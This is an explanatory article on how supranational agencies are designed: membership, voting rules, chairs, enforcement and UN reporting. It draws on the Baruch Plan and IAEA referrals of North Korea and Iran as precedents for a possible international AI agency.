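# Supranational agencies for AI: membership, chairs, enforcement and reporting to the UN

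## What a supranational agency is and the choices its founders make

A supranational agency is an international body whose decisions bind its members, or companies and people within them, even when a member voted against those decisions. Most international organizations only debate, gather information and give advice, and their member states then decide what to do. Governments, scholars and campaigners have proposed both kinds of body for artificial intelligence (AI), borrowing heavily from older organizations, such as those for aviation and nuclear energy.

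*International Authority* (Hooghe, 2017) finds the word "supranational" in the 1865 convention of the International Telegraphic Union, though it became popular only after the Second World War. The drafters of the 1951 treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community used it to describe the Community's executive, the High Authority. No European Union (EU) treaty has used the word since, although the EU is now the usual example of a supranational organization.

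### Treaties, recommendations and binding decisions

A treaty binds a state to terms it has read and ratified, but a state that joins an agency with binding powers also accepts decisions that nobody has yet written. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for example, was a contract among states with almost no institutions of its own. Hooghe includes its replacement, the World Trade Organization, in a count of 76 international organizations, but leaves out the General Agreement because it had neither a standing assembly nor an executive.

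Governments can give up their individual say in two ways, and many agencies combine them. They pool authority when they vote together and accept the result, so a government that loses the vote must comply even with a decision it strongly opposes. They delegate authority when they hand decisions to a body independent of any one of them, such as a secretariat or a court. The officials of that body may then pursue their own agenda.

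Founders must also decide how binding the agency's decisions will be. A recommendation creates no legal duty. The General Assembly, the UN organ in which every member state sits, may discuss almost anything, but Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter only let it recommend what states should do. Its decisions about money, however, do bind members. It approves the UN's budget and sets each member's share, and a state that falls two full years behind on its payments normally loses its vote.

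An agency can set standards that a state may opt out of, which are stronger than advice but weaker than commands. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards for air travel, and a state that departs from one must notify the organization immediately. *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, a paper by ICAO's council for the organization's assembly, explains that this duty does not extend to departures from recommended practices.

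The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a stronger version, under which amendments to its International Health Regulations take effect automatically for every state that does not reject them by a deadline. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, counts eleven states that rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven were waiting for their parliaments to approve them, while the other four, including the United States, seem to have had political reasons. The US health department (HHS) announced its decision one day before the deadline, in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), and claimed that the WHO would gain the ability to order global lockdowns. That claim is hard to reconcile with the regulations, under which the WHO's director-general issues recommendations on health measures. Still, the episode shows that even an opt-out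 rule can meet resistance.

On Hooghe's scale, a decision is binding if no state can opt out of it or postpone it, and partially binding if one state can do so while the others stay bound. Some decisions apply only after national ratification, which makes them more like new treaties than orders. A state may also keep the right to leave the organization. Hooghe does not think this cancels the organization's authority, since the state has to obey for as long as it stays.

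### Organs and officers

Most agencies have three main organs. Every member state sits in the plenary, also called a general conference or conference of the parties. The executive council, which some agencies call a board of governors, is smaller and takes most decisions between plenary sessions. The secretariat is the permanent staff, which prepares papers, runs programs and in some agencies sends inspectors. ICAO, for instance, has an assembly of 193 states, a council of 36 and a secretariat.

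The two top posts at an agency are easy to confuse because their titles vary so much. The chair presides over a plenary or council and is usually a member state's delegate, elected for a short term. The director-general heads the secretariat. ICAO calls these posts President of the Council and Secretary General. At the UN, the General Assembly elects a president for each session, the presidency of the Security Council rotates monthly among its members, and the Secretary-General runs the staff.

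A chair's power is mostly procedural. The United Nations' *How does a Security Council resolution get adopted?* describes the Council's president calling for a show of hands and reading out the result. A director-general can hold much more power. The WHO's director-general can declare an international health emergency, which is delegation in Hooghe's sense. Governments therefore care a lot about who fills such a post and who can block a candidate. The General Assembly appoints the UN Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where five states have a veto.

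### Seats and votes

Under the simplest rule, each state has one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, where Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. Votes can also be weighted, as at the International Monetary Fund, where a member's votes rise with its financial quota. If the agency has a council with fewer seats than there are member states, its founders also need a way to fill those seats. They can reserve seats for named states, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. They can also have seats filled by election, usually with a share for each region. The General Assembly elects the Security Council's other ten members for two-year terms, with regard to geographical balance.

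An international organization may admit other entities as members alongside states, according to a 2011 definition by the International Law Commission that UNEP, the UN's environment program, reproduces. In practice, governments hold nearly all the seats, though some proposals for AI would add companies and scientists.

The rule for counting votes matters as much as the seats. For example, a council of ten states might split six to four in favor of ordering an inspection.

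| Rule | What the proposal needs | Result at 6 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 of 10 votes | Passes |
| Two-thirds majority | 7 of 10 votes | Fails |
| Simple majority, with a veto for one state | 6 votes, and no vote against from that state | Passes if that state is among the six; fails if it is among the four |
| Weighted votes: the four opponents have 16 each, the six supporters 6 each | 51 of 100 votes | Fails, 36 to 64 |
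| Consensus | No objection from anyone | Fails |

Details of the voting rules can change these results. Many agencies count only members "present and voting", so abstentions are ignored. If one of the four opponents abstains, the count becomes 6 to 3, which is exactly two thirds, and the inspection goes ahead. A quorum, the minimum number of members that must be present for a vote to count, can help the opponents instead. If the quorum is seven, the four opponents can block the vote by staying away.

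Consensus in effect gives every member a veto, yet many bodies prefer it even where their rules allow a vote. One reason, according to Hooghe, is that it may make little sense to outvote the states that would have to carry out the decision. An unwritten veto is less secure than a written one. Under an informal understanding of 1966, known as the Luxembourg Compromise, members of what is now the EU could block a decision that touched a vital national interest. When Britain tried to do this over farm prices in 1982, the other members refused to accept its veto.

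### Ties to the United Nations

A new body can be part of the UN itself. The Charter creates six principal organs, including the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Secretariat, and the Assembly and the Security Council may each set up subsidiary organs. Setting up a subsidiary organ is the quickest route because it needs no new treaty. But a subsidiary organ depends on its parent for its mandate, and the Assembly cannot give it a general power to bind states because the Assembly has no such power itself.

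A UN specialized agency has its own treaty, members and budget, and the UN does not control its decisions. Article 57 of the UN Charter limits the term to bodies with wide international responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields, such as the WHO and ICAO. Under Article 63, the UN's Economic and Social Council, which has 54 elected members, negotiates an agreement with the agency, and the General Assembly has to approve it. The Council may then arrange to receive regular reports from the agency and pass its comments to the Assembly. It may also arrange for agency representatives to speak at its meetings, without a vote, and for its own representatives to attend the agency's meetings. The Assembly also examines the agency's administrative budget but can only make recommendations about it.

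Other bodies stay independent and sign a relationship agreement outside Articles 57 and 63, as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons both did. The agency's statute and the agreement then determine what the UN receives. For weapons agencies, this can include a referral, which is a formal report of a breach to the Security Council or the General Assembly. Founders may also choose to have no formal tie to the UN.

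### The Security Council's power and its limits

Referral to the Security Council matters because all UN members agree, in Article 25 of the Charter, to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. They give this consent when they join, so a state has to comply even if it has no seat on the Council or argued against the measure.

The Security Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first find, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define these terms, so the Council would judge whether a dangerous AI project qualified. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade and communications, and authorize military action under Article 42 if those measures fail or would be inadequate. Article 48 obliges members to carry out the decisions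 themselves and through the international agencies they belong to. The orders are addressed to states and usually apply to a company through its government's laws. EU institutions, by contrast, can address a binding decision directly to a company.

The Council has fifteen members, and a decision needs nine votes. On anything other than procedure, Article 27 requires those nine to include the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A vote against by any of the five defeats a proposal, even if the other fourteen members support it. The Charter's drafters expected these countries to keep an important role in maintaining peace, according to the United Nations' page *Vote and Majority Required*.

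In practice, the Council applies this wording less strictly and does not count a permanent member's abstention as a veto. In August 1947 the British representative wanted to abstain on a question about Indonesia without blocking the result. The Council's president, from Syria, replied that the Council had long accepted that an abstention is not a veto, and nobody objected. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a page on Council procedure, reproduces the president's statement. Nine elected members could therefore, in theory, pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstained. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, although Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* describes early disagreements over what counted as procedural.

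A state that is party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI. No such duty applies under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself. The United States and China, home to the leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), both have a veto, so an AI agency could not rely on the Council for enforcement against either country.

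### Why proposals for AI reach for such bodies

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists three reasons why researchers want international rules in addition to national ones. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so countries will probably need to cooperate to check compliance. Harm from AI can cross borders. Competing states may also neglect safety for fear of falling behind.

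These are reasons for an agreement, but an agreement does not have to create an agency. The case for a standing agency rests more on the need to revise rules quickly. Many proposals regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues review run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. One proposal would have states meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while other researchers favor revising it every couple of months. A treaty that needed fresh ratification for each change could hardly keep up.

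An agency might not keep up with AI progress either. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the pace of that progress among the main difficulties for a body that sets standards, along with persuading states to join. The paper describes four possible institutions: one to build scientific consensus, one to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, one to spread access to AI and one to conduct safety research. Only the standard-setting body, for which the paper cites ICAO and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents, comes close to a supranational agency.

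Existing efforts also leave out most countries. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a UN advisory body's finding that seven wealthy countries belonged to all of the prominent AI governance initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred belonged to none. Chesterman thinks the more important divide may be between governments and companies. Of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022, companies released all but three. An agency whose members are all states therefore needs some way to reach companies.

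Anyone comparing these designs can put the same four questions to each founding text:

1. Who sits and votes?
2. How are the chair and the executive head chosen?
3. Whom do decisions bind, and who enforces them?
4. What does the UN see, through reports or through a representative?

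## The Baruch Plan for an atomic authority without a veto

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. States that broke its rules would face punishment that no great power could veto. Governments never created the authority, but the proposal was the first full design of a supranational agency for a dangerous technology.

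Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had set up in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. The Commission had one representative from each of the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada, according to *The Security Council*, a chapter of the UN's yearbook for 1946–47. The Commission could only draft proposals and send them to the Council.

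### Why the American plan went beyond inspection

The plan began as a report by five consultants to the State Department: David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency; J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb; and three company executives. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report because Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired the committee that supervised the consultants.

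Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered the simplest idea, a treaty to outlaw atomic bombs and send inspectors to check. They unanimously rejected it. Much of the process is the same for making power-station fuel and bomb material, so inspectors at a legal plant would have to work out what its owners intended. The consultants cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, yet few good scientists would want a job that was largely a search for bad faith. Governments would also go on suspecting each other, which would give each of them a motive to start a secret program.

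The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly on the activities that could supply a bomb program: mining and refining uranium and thorium, enriching uranium, producing plutonium and researching atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest, including running small research reactors and some power reactors, under light controls. The monopoly would make inspection much easier, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The Authority's engineers would also be at the front of their field, and so more likely than outside police to recognize a hidden plant.

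This design relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so an agency that controlled all uranium would control the raw material of every bomb. The consultants also relied on "denaturing", a treatment that was supposed to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs unless someone reversed it in a complex plant. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that no such treatment is technically possible, though people believed in it at the time. Without it, the power reactors that the consultants wanted to leave in national or private hands look much less safe. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and they made redrawing it part of the Authority's job.

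The Authority would have no army to defend its plants. Barnard and colleagues wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries instead, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar facilities on theirs.

The consultants wrote less about organization. The Authority would be a subsidiary agency of the UN with its own charter and an internationally recruited staff. A UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it, much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to open the site. The consultants did not propose voting rules or a way to choose the Authority's leaders, and they thought such questions should wait until governments had negotiated.

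### What Baruch added

President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, as the American delegate to the Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Baruch presented the official American plan on 14 June 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces in full. He kept the Authority, although he left more room than the consultants had for private companies in mining and refining. His main addition concerned punishment. The consultants had designed a system that would warn other nations early enough to act. Baruch wanted the treaty itself to fix penalties for five violations:

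1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
2. possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed
4. willfully interfering with the Authority's work
5. running a dangerous project without a license or against its terms

Baruch asked for an exception to the Security Council veto, limited to atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

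*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946) relayed to Moscow Baruch's more detailed proposals of 5 December 1946, which explain how the exception would work. The permanent members would promise in a separate treaty not to use their veto to shield a violator, and the Charter's wording would stay the same. Baruch did not say how many votes a punishment would then need. Under the Council's ordinary rule at the time, seven of its eleven members would have been enough.

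Control would pass to the Authority in stages set out in its charter. One of its early tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would release some information during the negotiations and more after ratification, and would hand over control of its plants as each stage required. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control and punishment was working. Under the December proposals, the UN Commission would decide when each stage was complete.

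Like the consultants, Baruch said little about who would run the Authority. He wanted it to recruit staff for proven competence and, as far as possible, internationally. He did not mention a council, a chair, an executive head or a budget in his speech. The December proposals added that every UN member could join with equal rights and duties, and that the system would start only after the members essential to its success had ratified the treaty. Those members presumably included the Soviet Union, which could then have stopped the plan by staying out.

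### The Soviet counterproposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and punish violators under their own laws. The ban would bind all states, including those outside the UN, once the Security Council had approved it and the permanent members, who would keep their veto, had ratified it.

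Gromyko defended the veto by arguing that agreement among the great powers was the basis of the Security Council's work and that Baruch's exception contradicted the Charter, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* for the *New York Herald Tribune*. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly in October that the American plan was a device for keeping the atomic monopoly.

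Soviet views on inspection changed more. In July Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that he approved a call for permanent international inspection in November. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he still insisted on a veto over punishment.

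On 30 December the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No state had a veto in the Commission, which adopted its second report in September 1947 against Soviet opposition, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947) records. The Soviet Union could block the plan only at the next step, in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the December vote in the Security Council and describe the abstentions as an effective veto.

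The Commission's first report left the Authority's organization, financing, staffing and relations with UN organs for further study. In February 1947 the Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments, and in June it offered a design of its own, an International Control Commission. The two designs compare as follows:

| Question | Commission's report, December 1946 | Soviet proposal, June 1947 |
|---|---|---|
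| Who sits? | All UN members would join the treaty; no rule for a governing council | The states on the UN Atomic Energy Commission |
| Who leads? | Not stated | Not stated; the body would write its own rules of procedure |
| Whom do its decisions bind? | National atomic agencies | Nobody, apart from technical rules for plants; otherwise it would inspect and recommend |
| Who punishes violators? | Left to the treaty, with no veto | The Security Council, with the veto |
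| What does the UN see? | Reports of serious violations, to the General Assembly and the Security Council | Recommendations to the Security Council on violators |

The Soviet design was clearer about seats than the Baruch Plan, but it gave the agency much less power. The agency would have owned no mines or production plants, so its inspectors would have faced the problem that led the American consultants to reject inspection.

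Negotiations continued without agreement. In 1948 the United States proposed suspending the Commission's work, and most members supported the proposal. The Security Council merely passed the Commission's reports on to the General Assembly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The nuclear agency that governments created in 1957 has no monopoly on dangerous plants.

### Why the plan failed

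The Soviet amendments of February 1947 went well beyond the veto. They demanded, for example, that international inspection and management apply to all existing plants as soon as a treaty took effect. This would have opened American plants immediately, whereas Baruch's stages would have delayed their opening. Many people at the time nevertheless blamed the veto clause, and Kihss called it the only major point on which the Commission's members differed.

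American critics of Baruch doubted that the clause was worth fighting for. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued in September 1946 that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. This argument is strong for a great power caught building bombs, since punishing it would be dangerous however the Council voted, but weaker for the smaller offenses on Baruch's list. A quarrel over access for inspectors could count as willful interference, and without a veto the Soviet Union could have faced lawful sanctions whenever seven Council members wanted them. It had just lost a vote by ten to none, so it had good reason to expect to lose others. Baruch had told Americans that the clause was essential, which left him little room to give it up.

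The order of the stages was a harder problem. Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch's plan required it to give up both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned what they wanted and then left with little to lose. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided. The United States was sending its troops home and relied on the bomb to deter the large Soviet army in Europe, but it would have had to disarm within three months in reliance on a promise.

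A better schedule might not have solved this. Inspectors who saw enough to reassure Washington would also have seen much that Moscow considered vital to its safety. Barnard and colleagues had treated the schedule as a matter for negotiators, separate from whether the system could work, though they admitted that the schedule might decide whether governments accepted the plan. They also assured American readers that the United States would be in a favorable position if the transition collapsed at any point. Soviet readers could conclude that such a collapse would leave their own country at a disadvantage.

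Researchers on AI governance have paid most attention to this imbalance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Despite the Baruch Plan's failure, other researchers in the review want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, and a current campaign for an AI agency uses Baruch's name.

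The third explanation is that neither government wanted an agreement enough to take the risks. Stalin started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. The Wilson Center study shows Stalin and Molotov editing their proposals with care, but they would have done the same if they only wanted to look reasonable while denying Washington a political victory.

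Many American officials expected the United States to keep its atomic monopoly for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet atomic spies, had made trust even harder.

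Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail, though they warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. If Gromyko was right about Stalin, the third explanation matters most. A narrower veto clause and a fairer order of stages would have made the American offer easier to defend, but Stalin would probably still have refused it.

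## The International Atomic Energy Agency and referral to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on inspection, which the American consultants of 1946 thought could not work alone. Its inspectors check material and plants that governments and companies own. The agency's strongest step against a state that breaks its commitments is to report that state to the UN Security Council. People who want an international body for AI often start from this model.

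The agency grew out of a 1953 speech to the UN in which President Eisenhower proposed a body to allocate nuclear material for peaceful use. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then drafted its founding treaty, the Statute, which took effect in July 1957 (Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*). The Statute directs the agency to help members use nuclear energy and to check that they do not use this help to make weapons.

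### The General Conference and the Board

Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Conference approves the budget, new members and the choice of director-general, and it elects part of the Board of Governors. On most other matters it can only make recommendations. The Board has 35 seats and runs the agency between Conferences, including everything to do with inspections. According to Mayhew, many of the states that negotiated the Statute wanted the Conference to rank above the Board because they expected a few industrial countries to dominate the Board.

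Article VI of the IAEA's Statute creates two kinds of seat on the Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. In practice the Board designates 13 members, and a state can be redesignated indefinitely. The Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, half of them each year. A state that has held a regular regional seat cannot stand for it again immediately.

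| Region | Elected seats |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 |
| Africa | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| Far East | 1 |
| North America | 0 |
| Shared by the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East | 1 |
| Shared by Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |

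During the drafting of the Statute, Israel complained that no major organization chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". The Statute does not define "most advanced", so the states already on the Board decide who qualifies, and they generally choose themselves. During talks on enlarging the Board around 1970, the United States acknowledged that the designated seats were permanent in practice.

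The Board has grown from 23 seats to 35, but it has been hard to enlarge further. In 1999 the Conference approved an amendment that would raise the number to 43. An amendment takes effect only after two thirds of the members accept it. Mayhew counts 68 acceptances by 2025, when 120 were needed, and the number needed keeps rising as more states join. The amendment also requires the Board and the Conference, each by a 90 percent majority, to assign every member to a region. Twelve members still belong to no regional group, so they cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan was in the same position for more than thirty years before the Far East group admitted it.

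### The chair, the director-general and two-thirds votes

The Board elects its chair from among its governors after each annual Conference. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the chair serves for one year, cannot serve two terms in a row and can still vote as a governor. The rules call for a secret ballot without nominations. Neither the rules nor the Statute sets an order among regions, but in practice the regional groups take turns holding the chair.

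The director-general serves a four-year term under the Board's control. The Board appoints the director-general by a two-thirds majority, and the Conference has to approve the appointment. The Statute does not limit the number of terms. No state can veto a candidate, unlike in the appointment of the UN Secretary-General, but twelve governors voting together can block one.

Abstentions can decide such an election, because the Board counts only yes and no votes. In the 2009 race to succeed Mohamed ElBaradei, Yukiya Amano of Japan at first fell one vote short of two thirds, as Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head* reported. He won that July with 23 votes because one of the 35 governors abstained. If all of them had voted yes or no, he would have needed 24.

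The Board also needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget, change its own rules or reopen a question it settled within the past four months. The Conference needs two thirds for financial questions, amendments and suspending a member. A simple majority is enough for almost everything else, including a finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. No single member can block such a finding, though opponents could try to deny the Board its quorum of 24 by staying away.

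### Where the duty to accept inspections comes from

Joining the IAEA does not oblige a state to let inspectors in. Under Articles III and XII of its Statute, the agency applies safeguards (accounting checks and inspections) to projects it assists and wherever states ask for them. A separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, requires members without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency that covers all their nuclear material.

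The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, have no such duty. Each accepts inspections only at civilian sites it has offered. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspections only at particular sites.

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors compare the operators' records with their own measurements, and they use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. These methods are good for detecting that material has gone missing from declared plants, but poor for finding undeclared ones. Governments learned this in 1991, when inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons program in Iraq, which already had a safeguards agreement.

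The Board responded in 1997 by approving a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state may choose to sign. A state with a protocol must report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit and take samples from many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force. North Korea never signed one. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

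The agency cannot impose the protocol on a state, but it can create some new duties under agreements that the state has already accepted. If the Board decides that a step is "essential and urgent" for checking that no material has gone to weapons, it can call on the state to take that step without delay. The agency's inspectors cannot force their way into a building, and the agency cannot shut down a plant, confiscate a state's own uranium or fine a company.

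### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the Statute sets out what happens after a suspected breach:

1. The inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who passes the report to the Board.
2. The Board decides whether a breach has occurred. If so, it calls on the state to correct it at once.
3. The Board reports the breach to all members of the agency, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
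4. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and demand the return of materials that the agency or its members supplied. The Conference may suspend the state's membership rights.

The penalties in the last step suit the agency Eisenhower had in mind, which would have supplied much of the world's nuclear fuel. The agency never became a major supplier, so most states would lose little if penalized. Enforcement therefore depends mainly on referral, which only moves the case to the Security Council. The Council has stronger powers but may decide not to use them.

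Under Article XII.C, the Board "shall" report a breach, but the article sets no deadline. The Board has used this gap to delay reporting a state it has found in breach, so that the state has a chance to cooperate first.

### North Korea's case

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. Its government told inspectors that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples pointed to several rounds of separation over several years, which could have produced much more. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the NPT.

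On 1 April 1993 the Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council in the same resolution, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions. China cast one of the two votes against. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider and to admit inspectors, but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it would have taken effect. A year later, after the Board cut off technical aid, North Korea left the IAEA.

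An agreement with the United States in October 1994 achieved more than the referral had. North Korea froze its plutonium program under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. After that agreement collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and again announced that it was leaving the treaty. In February 2003 the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council a second time, by 31 votes to none with 2 abstentions. The Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors have not worked in the country since 2009.

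### Iran's case

Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974. Inspectors found years of undeclared nuclear work after an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site in 2002. In September 2005 the Board found Iran in breach by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report the case to the Security Council, a step Russia and China supported. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it refused (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

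The Council suspended those sanctions under a 2015 nuclear deal. Under the resolution that endorsed the deal, if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure to restore the sanctions in 2025. Iran, Russia and China reject the result as unlawful.

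The second referral began with a Board resolution on 12 June 2025, which the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces. The agency had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, which had belonged to a structured secret program until the early 2000s. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at undeclared locations, and Iran had given no technically credible explanation for them. The Board found that Iran was in breach and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It also found that the case raised questions for the Security Council, but it put off reporting the case to the Council.

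The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN News (2025), and Iran reportedly responded by announcing a new enrichment plant. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* describes another resolution in November 2025, after which Iran canceled an agreement on resuming inspections at those sites. A second war began in February 2026.

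In June 2026 the Board restated its finding but again put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the original finding. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports a vote of 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and one member unable to vote because it had not paid its dues. China, Russia and Niger voted against.

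| Board decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993: finding and report | 28 | 2 | 4 | Asked North Korea to admit inspectors; no sanctions |
| North Korea, February 2003: second finding and report | 31 | 0 | 2 | No sanctions until the bomb test of October 2006 |
| Iran, September 2005: finding | 22 | 1 | 12 | None; the Board had not yet reported the case |
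| Iran, February 2006: report | 27 | 3 | 5 | Demands in July 2006, sanctions from December |
| Iran, June 2025: finding | 19 | 3 | 11 | None; the Board put off its report |
| Iran, November 2025: demand for information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 | None; not a referral |
| Iran, June 2026: finding restated | 21 | 3 | 10 | None; the Board put off its report again |
| Iran, September 2026: report | 23 | 3 | 8 | New sanctions unlikely because Russia and China can veto them |

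A large majority on the Board has not guaranteed action by the Security Council. The 2003 vote was the most lopsided, but the Council did nothing about it for more than three years. The 2006 referral led to sanctions because Russia and China, which had supported the referral on the Board, were also willing to support sanctions in the Council. In 2026 both countries joined Iran in a statement that the new referral had no legal basis. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organization, called the new referral "an exercise in futility" in an interview (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The sanctions that returned in 2025 are also in difficulty. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, described the UN's sanctions committee as paralyzed when the referral arrived.

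France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the referral and presented it as a legal duty. In their joint statement to the Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they listed each occasion on which the Board had given Iran more time, and argued that patience had not improved cooperation. They said Iran had allowed no inspections in the latest reporting period.

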